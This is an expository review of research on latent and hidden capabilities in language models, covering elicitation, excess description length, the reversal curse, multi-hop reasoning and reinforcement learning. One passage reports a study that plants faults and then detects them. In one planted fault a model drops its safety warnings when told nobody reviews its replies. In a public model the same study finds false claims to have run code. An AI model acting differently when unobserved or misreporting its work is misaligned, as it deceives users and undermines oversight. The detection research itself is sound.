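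Tolman's rats, once they had explored a maze, could run it well after one meal. The mice had a slightly different advantage. They could not know which corridor would have water until they had tried both, but they learned this faster. The link to the brain recordings is indirect, because the researchers recorded neurons in different mice from those whose behaviour improved. Zhong and colleagues compare the effect to the way pretraining helps artificial neural networks learn later tasks faster.

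## What pretrained language models can do but do not show, 2020–2026

The mice that ran past pictures of leaves and circles learned to tell them apart without a water reward. A language model may likewise learn to solve logic puzzles in pretraining but still answer them incorrectly when first asked. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) cite the well-known finding that language models did badly on several tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, until researchers prompted them to write out their reasoning before answering. Scores then rose sharply, although the weights had not changed.

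Whether this counts as latent learning depends partly on whether pretraining really goes without reward.

### Is pretraining free of reward?

The loss in pretraining is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is 1 bit, and if it was one quarter, the loss is 2 bits. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss.

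Pretraining gives a model much more detailed feedback than food gives a rat in a maze. Food at the end of fourteen junctions rewards the whole run without showing the rat which turns were right. The model gets a correction at every piece of text, which pushes it towards the right piece even if it would never have chosen that piece itself. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning as imitation learning.

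A critic could still call a low loss a reward, just as the reinforcement theorists called relief and curiosity rewards. Developers can also turn prediction into a rewarded task. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reasons about what will come next and receives a reward if its prediction matches the text. The difference between a loss and a reward therefore depends partly on how developers set up the training, and it is more useful to ask what the feedback favours. In ordinary pretraining, the feedback favours accurate prediction and does not depend on whether a user gets a task done.

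Sometimes, though, predicting the text and doing the task are the same thing. If a web page gives a sentence in English and then in French, a model that predicts the French is translating, and the loss corrects it word by word. The internet also has many worked arithmetic problems, corrected programs and answered questions. Tolman and Honzik's unrewarded rats had no such examples or corrections. A closer comparison would be a rat that watched thousands of trained rats run the maze and had to guess each turn before they made it. Unlike a rat wandering the maze, it would not choose what it saw. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) calls pretraining text "passive data", in contrast to the data a model gathers from its own interactions.

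*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traced which pretraining documents most influenced a model's answers. A document that influenced the model's reasoning on one mathematical question tended to influence its reasoning on others of the same type, even though the answers differed. Factual questions showed no such pattern. The paper proposes that models learn procedures from documents that describe or demonstrate them.

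Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested how well models perform without demonstrations. In chess, a player whose king is under attack is in check and must end the attack on the next move. Marosi and Antal trained models on games in which no check occurs, then gave them the first check of other games. In 65 to 68 percent of these games, the legal reply that the models ranked highest was the move the player had made. For models with full training, the figure was 68 to 71 percent.

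A related model had checks in its training text, but Marosi and Antal left the replies out of the loss, so the model read them without being corrected on them. It put 48 percent of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2 percent for a fully trained model. A tester who counted only legal moves would have judged it very bad at answering checks, but it ranked the legal replies nearly as well as the fully trained model did. Because the model was never corrected on these replies, this case is closer to latent learning than translation is.

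### Images a model could make before ordinary prompts worked

Park and colleagues observed models during the stage of training when they had acquired an ability but did not yet show it. They used small models that generate images, which are much easier to examine than a language model. Each image showed a single coloured shape, and the prompt was a short list of numbers that specified its colour and size. The training set had 2,048 images each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, but no small blue circles. To draw a small blue circle, the model had to change colour and size independently, and early in training it drew something closer to one of the kinds in the training set.

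Park and colleagues saved copies of the model as it trained and tried to get small blue circles from each copy in three ways:

| Method | What the researchers did | When it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Gave the numbers for "small" and "blue" | From about 8,000 training steps, in some of five runs |
| Latent intervention | Added or subtracted the component for a property, such as blue, inside the network | From about 6,000 steps, consistently |
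| Overprompting | Exaggerated the colour, for example from 60 to 70 percent blue | From about 6,000 steps, consistently |

For roughly 2,000 training steps, each a single adjustment of the weights, the model could draw small blue circles but did not draw them in response to ordinary prompts. In some runs, ordinary prompts never produced them.

The interventions appear to have drawn on an ability the model already had, rather than forcing a blue circle from a model that had not learned to make one. The same interventions failed on copies from earlier in training, and two quite different ones began to work at about the same point. Park and colleagues also took the part of the network that processes prompts from a finished model and put it into earlier copies. Ordinary prompts then worked on copies from about the same point in training as the interventions did. Later training had apparently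 connected the prompt to the existing ability.

Incomplete labels can widen the gap between what a model can do and what ordinary prompts elicit. In another experiment, Park and colleagues trained models on red triangles, with the word "red" blanked out of half the prompts for them, and tested whether the models could draw a blue triangle. Overprompting produced blue triangles reliably after about 1,000 steps, but ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. The models had learned to associate "triangle" with red because the blanked prompts didn't mention the colour.

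The gap between what a model can do and what ordinary prompts elicit can also persist throughout training. Park and colleagues trained a model on photographs of celebrities' faces that included no women in hats. Ordinary prompts never reliably produced a woman in a hat in 2 million training steps, but an intervention inside the network could do so from about 500,000 steps.

These are simple properties, and most of the evidence comes from toy pictures, so Park and colleagues offer the wider claim about generative models as a hypothesis. To use their method, a researcher must also know exactly which skill to look for and which numbers represent it. Language models have no known setting for a skill such as algebra, so researchers studying them have mostly measured how much they must change a model before a skill appears.

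### How little has to change

A modern language model has billions of parameters, or weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Donoway and others, fine-tuned models by changing only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. If a pretrained model scored 20 percent on a test and full fine-tuning raised its score to 80 percent, those results would correspond to a score of up to 50 percent in the first case and 77 percent in the second.

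This suggests elicitation because so few parameters can't hold much of a skill. A hundred 16-bit parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of plain text. The rest of what the model needs for the task must come from the parameters that stayed fixed. The pattern held across task types, model sizes and model families. A logistic curve fitted the recovery, which was slow at first, then steep, then slow again near the top.

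The figure of half is the best case, and closing the last part of the gap takes far more parameters than closing the first. Some of the improvement in that last part could come from teaching the model something new rather than bringing out what it could already do. The parameter counts are upper bounds, since fewer might be enough if they were chosen better.

A competing approach counts everything needed to adapt the model, whether parameters, training examples or a prompt. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, sought to clarify a 2023 claim that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while later training mostly teaches it which format to use. Critics had objected that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced both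 terms with the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program can use the model's weights.

They tested this on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Without adaptation, their three pretrained models got between 2.6 and 29.6 percent right. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 percent. A program of about the same size raised a smaller model's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard scale.

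Vergara-Browne and colleagues also ran their methods on networks with random weights. On the mathematics problems, a random version of Olmo3-7B scored at most 1.1 percent, against 67.6 percent for the pretrained version, so the adaptation alone could not have taught school mathematics. On a test of following instructions, however, the random network reached 26.6 percent. A score on that test should therefore be credited to pretraining only to the extent that it exceeds what a random network reaches with the same adaptation.

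How superficial the adaptation looks depends on the target score. A few hundred bytes brought a large gain in mathematics, but SmolLM3, the smallest of the models, kept improving until the adaptation reached about 6.2 gigabytes. The hypothesis's defenders were therefore right about middling scores, but critics were right that fine-tuning on a few examples leaves a lot of performance to gain at the top of the range. Finding a short program proves that a model needed little help, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it needed a lot, because no general procedure can compute the shortest program.

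### Excess description length

A training example adds to program length even if the model learned nothing from it. Donoway and colleagues proposed excess description length (EDL), a measure that tries to count only the useful part.

They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends the answers one at a time, in a code based on the model's probabilities, so that more probable answers take fewer bits. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, though she never sent him its weights.

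Some of the bits Alice sent went into improving the model. Others were unavoidable, because even the finished model would be unsure of some answers. EDL subtracts the unavoidable part:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, L is the finished model's average loss on new examples, and Σ sums the differences over all training examples.

Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, and each model's loss falls from 2 bits to 0.2, which means the probability it gives the right answer rises from 25 percent to about 87 percent. The first model's loss stays at 2 bits for two examples and then drops at once to 0.2. Only those two examples add to its EDL, at 1.8 bits each, for a total of 3.6 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 100 examples and is on average 0.9 bits above its final level, so its EDL is about 90 bits. The two models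 have the same scores before and after training, but the second took in 25 times as much information.

If the answers in the training set are random, the EDL is about zero however long the training lasts, as it should be. A model may memorise the answers, but this doesn't help it with new questions, so its loss on each new example and its final test loss both stay close to its initial loss.

The total can mislead if the training set is very small. Stopping the two models after ten examples gives:

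| | EDL after 10 examples | Per example | EDL after 100 examples | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden fall | 3.6 bits | 0.36 | 3.6 bits | 0.036 |
| Steady fall | about 1 bit | 0.1 | about 90 bits | 0.9 |

After ten examples, the steady learner has absorbed less than the sudden one because it has hardly learned anything yet. As the training set grows, the average amount absorbed per example falls for the sudden learner, since every example after the second is redundant, but rises for the steady learner, at least until the model has covered most of what there is to learn.

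Donoway and colleagues look for this pattern in real models. EDL per example should fall from the start if a model already has the skill, but rise first if training has to teach it.

### Telling elicitation from teaching

*Bits That Count*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, applied the measure to real language models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step problems. It reports that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large share of its best possible score.

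On its own, this result is a little circular. If researchers call a skill latent because the model learned it from a few bits, they cannot also treat this as evidence that latent skills take only a few bits to learn. They need a case where they know beforehand whether the model has the skill.

Donoway and colleagues tested the measure on tasks where training had looked like teaching rather than elicitation. They first trained the model on the underlying skill in another form, such as multiplication written with operators, and then measured the original task. Training on it now looked like elicitation. The amount of information the model needed had fallen by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the amount per example now fell from the start. This is strong evidence that the measure responds to what a model has learned beforehand, because the researchers had put the skill there themselves. It is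 less clear how well the measure works for skills that a model picked up in fragments from billions of pages.

The results held for Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. When Donoway and colleagues shuffled the answers, EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should.

Developers often leave a model's own weights unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter. Donoway and colleagues also found that an adapter can absorb less information for a skill the model already had than for a new one. For existing skills, adapters began to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter. For new skills, they did not fall behind until about 1 bit per parameter or more. An adapter with 1,000 parameters would thus reach its limit at 10 to 100 bits for an existing skill and at 1,000 bits or more for a new one. Donoway and colleagues leave the theoretical basis for these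 thresholds as an open question.

### Fast gains without a hidden skill

Learning the format of an answer can look like elicitation. Suppose a model must reply "The answer is" followed by one of four letters, and it cannot predict which letter is right. At first the wording adds 10 bits to its loss and the letter adds 2. After two examples the model has learned the wording, and its loss has dropped from 12 bits to 2. Over 100 examples the EDL is 20 bits, all from the first two, but the model is still no better than chance at choosing the letter.

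Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the reply that contains the answer. In this example the loss on the letter stays at 2 bits throughout, so the EDL is correctly zero. This doesn't solve the problem completely, because a model that doesn't yet expect a letter may start with a loss of 5 bits on that character. An example or two will bring the loss down to 2 bits, which is chance level for four options, so a tester needs to check that it falls below that.

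Format is harder to separate from skill when the reply contains long reasoning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 parameters (26 bytes) in a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion parameters, and its score on GSM8K rose from 76 to 91 percent. They suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions.

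The size of that gain depends on the starting score. In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues took their starting scores from another team's evaluation, which gave the same untrained model 88.2 percent on the same problems. Training thirteen parameters raised that to 91.8 percent. Much of the first gain may therefore have come from adapting to the format of the questions or the way answers were marked. On problems from a harder competition, the score rose from 30 to 54.5 percent. A change in answer format seems less likely to explain that rise, although longer solutions might. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included similar problems. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many parameters to reach the same performance.

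The number of parameters a skill requires also depends partly on the training method. With supervised fine-tuning, 13 parameters raised the first score only to 83 percent, and Morris and colleagues found that this method needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They suggest that supervised training makes the model imitate everything in a written solution, including incidental details such as the author's choice of words, while a reward depends only on whether the answer is right. The same small number of parameters could therefore be enough to elicit a skill with one training method but not with another. EDL can't yet help answer the separate question of whether reinforcement learning can also build new skills, because Donoway and colleagues developed the measure only for supervised training.

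Even within supervised training, changing the settings can change the EDL. Suppose a model's loss starts at 2 bits and each example closes half of the remaining gap to 0.2. Over 100 examples, the EDL is 3.6 bits. With smaller updates, each example might close only a twentieth of the gap, and the EDL would be about 35 bits. The model and data are the same and the final score is nearly the same, but the model trained with smaller updates appears to have learned ten times as much. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as real, since some methods do extract information more efficiently. A tester therefore can't establish whether a skill was latent from a single EDL figure, and has to compare figures from the same method.

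EDL is also an average over the test questions. A rule that saves 1 bit on one question in a hundred adds only about 0.01 bits per example. If those rare questions concern something dangerous, a tester who sees a low EDL could miss the change that matters, unless they build a test from questions of that kind.

### Cheap to learn, costly to bring out

The hardest problem is that a model may need little training to show a skill it did not already have. Marosi and Antal took the chess models that had received no correction on replies to check, restored the corrections, and measured how much more training the models needed to reach a set level. The models needed at most 0.1 to 0.78 percent of the training that a new model of the same size needed. The figure was 3.1 to 7.5 percent when it included 50 preparatory steps that contained none of the restored material.

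Marosi and Antal tested whether trained models simply learn anything faster than new ones. They made up a rule of equal difficulty by scrambling the names of the moves in a fixed way. New models learned the scrambled rule and the real one at practically the same speed, but the trained models needed between 2.4 and 16 times as much training for the scrambled rule. Their advantage was therefore largely specific to chess as people play it, which would be expected if they had already learned part of the skill.

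The models hadn't already learned everything they needed to answer a check. The first stretch of restored training moved about a third of the model's probability away from moves that ignored the check but left its ranking of the legal replies unchanged, so it added a missing rule to a judgement the model already had. The new learning could also be narrow. One model that had never seen a check was trained on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which a player can't block. The probability it put on legal moves in such positions rose from 57 to 90 percent, but in positions where blocking was the only legal reply, it fell from 39 to 35 percent. If the model had already had a general grasp of check that training only needed to bring out, practice on knight checks should have helped in both kinds of position. In this case, the small amount of training seems instead to have taught the model something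 new, which it learned quickly because of everything else it had learned.

Test scores barely predicted how quickly models would learn a withheld skill. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that all scored near the bottom and asked which would need less training to learn it. Predictions based on the scores were right 53 percent of the time, close to chance. Predictions based on how well a model with the same general progress would do if it had been trained on the withheld data were right 85 percent of the time.

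A behaviour can be present in a model even if it is hard to elicit. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested whether training a random share of a model's parameters could reveal faults that appear only in unusual circumstances. They built five models with such faults, and a control without the fault for each. One faulty model stopped warning users about obvious dangers when its instructions said that nobody would review its replies. Ten kinds of trick prompt did not reveal a difference between the faulty models and their controls. The researchers then trained both groups on examples that openly showed the fault, letting only 5 percent of the parameters change, and all five faulty models took it up more strongly than their controls.

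The gap between the two models depended on the share of parameters. With too few, neither model learned anything, and with all of them, both learned the fault and the gap disappeared. For most of the five faults, the gap was widest between 3 and 10 percent.

Kane and colleagues then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model in which nobody had planted a fault. An earlier search by other researchers had found prompts that made it falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at a user or recommend hard drugs. Training 5 percent of an adapter's parameters on false claims about code had 64 percent of the effect of training the whole adapter. For the outbursts and the drug advice, the figure was zero. The model could presumably write an angry outburst for a character in a novel, so it probably lacked the tendency to direct one at a user. A behaviour can therefore take a lot of training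 to bring out because a model seldom does it, even when the model already has the necessary skill.

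## Where neural networks fail to learn what they do not yet need, 2023–2026

Pretraining can give a model skills it doesn't show, but the model can also fail to learn things that its training text plainly implies. A model trained on a sentence that names a man's mother may still be unable to name that woman's son. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that such failures count against comparing neural networks with Tolman's rats. In their view, a network that learns by adjusting its weights stores what the current task uses, but often misses what the same experience implies for another task.

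### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models on facts about invented people, such as who had composed a certain piece of music. Some documents gave the description first and then the name. After training on these, the largest model could supply the name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 percent. When the documents gave the name first, the scores were 50 percent in the trained direction and zero in reverse. Smaller models failed in the same way. Paraphrasing each fact 30 times didn't help, nor did including other facts in both orders so that the model could learn the pattern.

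The model could have learned the reversed fact but scored zero because it did not express it. Berglund and colleagues therefore also checked the probabilities it assigned to names. Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. If it had partly learned the reversed fact, the correct name should have been at least slightly more probable.

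GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time, even with ten tries. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, and its developers may have trained it to avoid revealing personal information. However, models without that kind of training showed the same imbalance.

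The cause seems to be how the training loss works. When a model trains on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle", the loss corrects its prediction of "Aristotle" from "Plato taught", but it doesn't train the model to predict "Plato" from "Aristotle", because "Plato" comes first. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model, showing that training on forward facts alone leaves the block of weights that would hold the reversed facts at zero.

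Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested the explanation by changing what the network had to predict. Some of their models learned by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. On the invented celebrities, models trained with two such methods answered 86 and 45 percent of the reversed questions correctly, while models trained on ordinary next-word prediction answered almost none. Coda-Forno and colleagues then stopped hiding the names, so the models never had to predict a name from a description, and both scores fell to zero.

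Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that even the successful models had probably stored a fact and its reverse as two separate entries, rather than learning a single fact that works in both directions. Inside the networks, the patterns of activity for the two were far apart, and a simple statistical test could not reliably identify the step from one to the other. The test could, however, have missed a more complicated link.

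### Plato, Aristotle and four questions

A model can usually reverse a fact if the sentence stating it is in its context, the text the model is currently processing. Both names are then available at once, and pretraining includes many texts that state a relation and later restate it in reverse. From these, the model learns a general way of using such sentences, which it can apply to new ones.

Lampinen and colleagues use this contrast to say more exactly what the networks fail to learn. They write a training example as [x, t, f(x, t)]. Here x is the input, such as the sentence about Plato, t is a cue that sets the task, such as "Who did Plato teach?", and f(x, t) is the correct output, "Aristotle". A second cue, t′, sets a different task on the same input, such as "Who taught Aristotle?" The model has learned to handle that sort of question from other examples. Finally, x′ is a context without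 the sentence. This gives four cases:

| Question | Sentence in the context (x) | Sentence not in the context (x′) |
|---|---|---|
| "Who did Plato teach?" (t) | Succeeds | Succeeds after training |
| "Who taught Aristotle?" (t′) | Succeeds | Usually fails |

Real models can answer all four, because the internet mentions Plato and Aristotle in every order. The table instead describes what happens when a fact appears in training in only one form. The three successes show that the model has retained the fact and can reverse facts of this kind. The fourth case tests latent learning, and Lampinen and colleagues predict that the model will fail even if it would have assigned a high probability to t′ as a question following the sentence.

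Their sketch does not clearly define which tasks are "sufficiently different", as they more or less acknowledge. In ordinary text it is also hard to tell where the input ends and the task begins.

### Codes, categories and unused goals

Lampinen and colleagues tested the prediction on four sets of problems using networks they trained from scratch. They compared an ordinary network with one that had "oracle retrieval", which put at least one relevant past document or episode into its context, usually along with some irrelevant ones.

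| Problem | What the test required | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebooks | Encoding symbols seen only in a code's definition | Close to zero | Very good |
| Simple reversals | Reversing a fact seen only forwards | Close to zero | Very good |
| Invented categories | Reversals and two-step inferences | Fairly good with strong associations, worse without | Somewhat better, mainly without strong associations |
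| Mazes | Reaching an object never used as a goal in that maze | Low | Significantly better, but far from perfect |

The codebook result is perhaps the strangest. The training text fully defined 4,096 codes, each translating 40 symbols into others. It also gave examples of encoded messages, but for some codes, the examples left out certain symbols. The network could recite the definitions of those symbols, and could encode them when the definitions were in its context. Without the definitions in context, it could not encode a message made up of those symbols, although a person who can recite a codebook can normally use it.

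For the simple reversals, the network learned 20,000 facts forwards and 19,800 of them backwards as well. Despite this extensive evidence that the relations are reversible, it got almost none of the other 200 right in reverse.

The category results show where the prediction has limits. If every other bird in the training text has wings, a network can guess that eagles have wings without combining "eagles are birds" with "birds have wings". The ordinary network did fairly well when it could rely on such associations, but its scores fell when the wrong answers came from the same branch of the category tree, where associations helped less.

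The mazes were modelled on Tolman's experiments. Each contained 20 objects, and the agent could see only the five-by-five square of floor tiles around it. In each maze, 15 objects served as goals during training and the other five never did, though the agent passed them many times. One version of the agent learned by reinforcement learning from images, and also had to reconstruct what it saw so that it couldn't ignore the unused objects. Another learned by imitating the best routes, with the maze drawn in text characters. Both were much worse at finding the unused objects than the objects that had served as goals, and some of their successes came from wandering until they found the object.

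Lampinen and colleagues compare these agents with rats that explored a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty. Spence and Lippitt's thirsty rats would be a closer comparison, because the agents were always pursuing some other goal as they passed the unused objects. When those rats later became hungry, they did not go to the food they had passed. The agents' maze experiment therefore shows a weakness in the networks, but it does not show that a rat in the same position would have done better.

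### Retrieval and the hippocampus

Retrieval helps because it turns the hardest of the four cases into an easier one. If retrieval brings "Plato taught Aristotle" back into the context, the model only has to reverse a sentence that is already there. Developers already use a version of this called retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the prompt.

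Control experiments ruled out some simpler explanations. Neither retrieving irrelevant documents nor training the ordinary network on much larger batches of examples improved performance on reversals. The network also had to be trained to use its context. In the main reversal experiment, an eighth of the training examples stated a fact in both directions within one document. When Lampinen and colleagues removed those examples, the network with retrieval got only about 12 percent of the held-out reversals right, and a similar change cut the codebook score to about 6 percent.

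Lampinen and colleagues connect retrieval with episodic memory, the memory of particular experiences. Episodic memory depends in part on a brain region called the hippocampus. According to an established theory, the hippocampus learns quickly from single events, while the cortex slowly builds up general knowledge from many of them. Researchers first proposed this theory to explain how an animal can learn something new without overwriting what it already knows. Lampinen and colleagues propose that episodic memory also lets an animal return to an old experience and use it for a purpose it did not have at the time.

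If so, damage to the hippocampus should impair latent learning, but the evidence is mixed. In 1968 D. P. Kimble and E. G. Greene reported that rats with hippocampal lesions showed no latent learning. In 1982 Kimble and two other colleagues published evidence that such rats do show it. Studies of people with amnesia after hippocampal damage are also divided, and some latent learning seems to be impaired while some seems to remain intact. Lampinen and colleagues claim only that episodic memory contributes to some forms of latent learning, which is about as much as these results support.

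Using an oracle also makes the remedy look easier than it is. The oracle always supplied the relevant past episode, and finding that episode is a large part of the problem. For the agents that learned by imitation, the researchers had to select episodes from the same maze that included the target object and began at or near the agent's current position, which comes close to giving the agent directions. The version they published in June 2026 adds a test in which performance declines as the network retrieves more memories at once.

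MERLIN, an agent built by Wayne and colleagues, retrieved its own memories without an oracle. But it had to search only a single episode, and its cue was the object it needed to find. A model trained on billions of pages has far more to search, and a question such as "Who taught Aristotle?" may share few words with the passage that answers it.

The alternative is to do the work in advance. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) describes putting training material into a model's context, having the model draw inferences from it, and adding those inferences to the training data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact in the reversed text. They explain that trillions of words of ordinary text don't remove the problem, because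 most facts are rare. Preparing in advance resembles Dyna's rehearsal of imaginary steps, except that Dyna can rehearse after the goal is set, while developers have to guess which questions people will ask later.

### Facts that no single document states

Other experiments seem to contradict Lampinen and colleagues. In one, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on documents containing only distances between known cities and an unidentified "City 50337". The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about the local food, with none of those distances in its context. Models fine-tuned only on the results of individual coin tosses could report whether the coin was biased. Others fine-tuned only on pairs of numbers could write down the function connecting them and compute its inverse.

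Fine-tuning also worked better than putting the same documents in the context, whereas the opposite was true for reversals. The results were unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complicated functions, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

Both sets of findings suggest that a model learns an implied fact when that fact makes the training text easier to predict, whether or not any document states it. Representing City 50337 as Paris lets a model predict hundreds of distances at once, so lowering the loss pushes it towards that solution. Once the model has made the connection, it can apply everything it already knew about Paris to the city. By contrast, storing "Aristotle's teacher was Plato" does not help a model predict the last word of "Plato taught Aristotle". On this account, learning the city's identity is not latent learning in the strict sense, because training favoured it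 all along, but the model's ability to name the city and discuss its food is a by-product that training did not directly favour.

Lampinen and colleagues discuss a case that is harder to fit into this account. A model was trained on documents stating that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and, separately, on documents stating that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When prompted to respond as Latent AI's chatbot, it answered in German. Lampinen and colleagues reply that a chain of associations might be enough to produce the German, and that success rates in such experiments are usually low. Both points are reasonable, but researchers could attribute nearly any success to association unless they measure the associations beforehand.

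### Have larger models closed the gap?

Language models often fail to combine facts they can recall separately when they have to answer at once. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. One question, about the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, required joining two facts. The memory tests included only questions for which the model could recall each fact separately. Three of the models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered every two-fact question correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37 to 64 percent from memory. With four facts to join, they answered at most 12 percent correctly from memory, which is roughly the rate expected if each of the three joins had an even chance of failing.

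One reason may be that a model retrieves the linking fact too late to use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes evidence that a network often retrieves the linking fact, here the director's name, but its later layers fail to use it.

Models can also fail to combine facts that are in their context. Given a list of connections among 50 to 60 points, the same three models could nearly always name a point's direct neighbour, but could name a point two steps away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. Learning to combine two steps also takes a lot of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens, correctly answered only about half of a very simple set of two-step questions, when guessing would get a third right. Most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt contained some unrelated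 text.

However, most current models can write out their reasoning before answering, and what they write becomes part of their context. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on facts about invented categories, then used reinforcement learning to train it to recall and combine such facts in writing. On two-step inferences, it did about as well as a model with the entire training set in its context. The improvement carried over to a second set of categories, which had been included in the fine-tuning but not in the reinforcement learning. Adding ready-made inferences about the first set to the training data did not improve performance on the second.

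Pure reversals remained difficult. Chaudhry and colleagues asked the model which invented person was a record-breaking diver who swam with a mythical sea monster. In a successful attempt, it went through one name after another, recalled what each person was known for, and rejected the architects and astronauts until it reached the diver. It used the forward facts it had learned to check each guess, without reversing any of them.

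This works only if the model produces the right name. The experiment had 120 names, so a model that tried 20 at random would find the right one a sixth of the time, even if it checked them perfectly. Chaudhry and colleagues trained the model to produce names from the list, but it still did much worse than a model with the facts in its context. Without written reasoning, sixteen attempts were no better than one.

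A model that gets a question wrong may therefore get it right when given time to reason, a search tool or a long document in its context. If it reasons its way to the answer without looking anything up, the facts must have come from its weights. But if software supplies the document, the model may have contributed only the ability to use it. Testers have to test reasoning separately from the use of supplied documents to find out what the weights contain, but should allow both to find out what a user could do with the model.

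## Does reinforcement learning reveal skills or build them? 2025–2026

Reinforcement learning (RL) helped a Gemini model recall facts one by one and combine them in writing, which let it answer questions it had been getting wrong. Training may have built this skill, or the model may already have had it but rarely used it. Excess description length can't yet distinguish these possibilities for RL, so researchers usually compare a model's results over many attempts at each problem before and after training.

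### Pass@k

The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If every attempt has the same probability p of success, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose p, the chance of success on a single attempt, is 0.001. A tester who asks once will almost certainly see a failure and may conclude that the model lacks the skill. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

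Testers don't know p, so they collect n answers, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of the possible sets of k answers would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With one correct answer in ten, pass@5 is 1 − 126 ÷ 252, or 50 percent. When k equals n, a problem scores 1 if any of the n answers is correct and 0 otherwise.

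If RL only makes existing successes more frequent, the trained model should do better at k = 1, but the original model should catch up as k grows. If RL adds skills, the trained model should stay ahead.

### Original models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, using mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics collection, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained version.

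Training can raise a model's average success rate while leaving it unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Suppose the original model solves one problem in 10 percent of attempts and another in 1 percent, and training raises the first figure to 90 percent but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5 to 45 percent, but average pass@256 falls from about 96 to 50 percent because the original model would probably have solved the second problem at least once in 256 attempts. In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. Part of the reason is that trained models give less varied answers. Making their answers more random helped a little, but they still fell behind the original models.

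This kind of test can detect new skills. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on long written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and its pass@k stayed well above the original model's. They then calculated how probable the solutions from the model trained with reinforcement learning were under the original model, and found that they were among the solutions the original model was most likely to write. This evidence is less convincing because it comes from only two competition problems, with 16 answers from each model.

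In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. They gave the original model 64 attempts at each problem, and it solved all 29.

These problems were not very hard for the original model, though. It solved them in 23.5 percent of its attempts on average, and had failed them only in a test where it always chose the most probable next piece of text. A perfect score on 29 problems also doesn't rule out exceptions. If one in ten such problems were beyond the original model, a sample of 29 would still contain none of them about 5 percent of the time.

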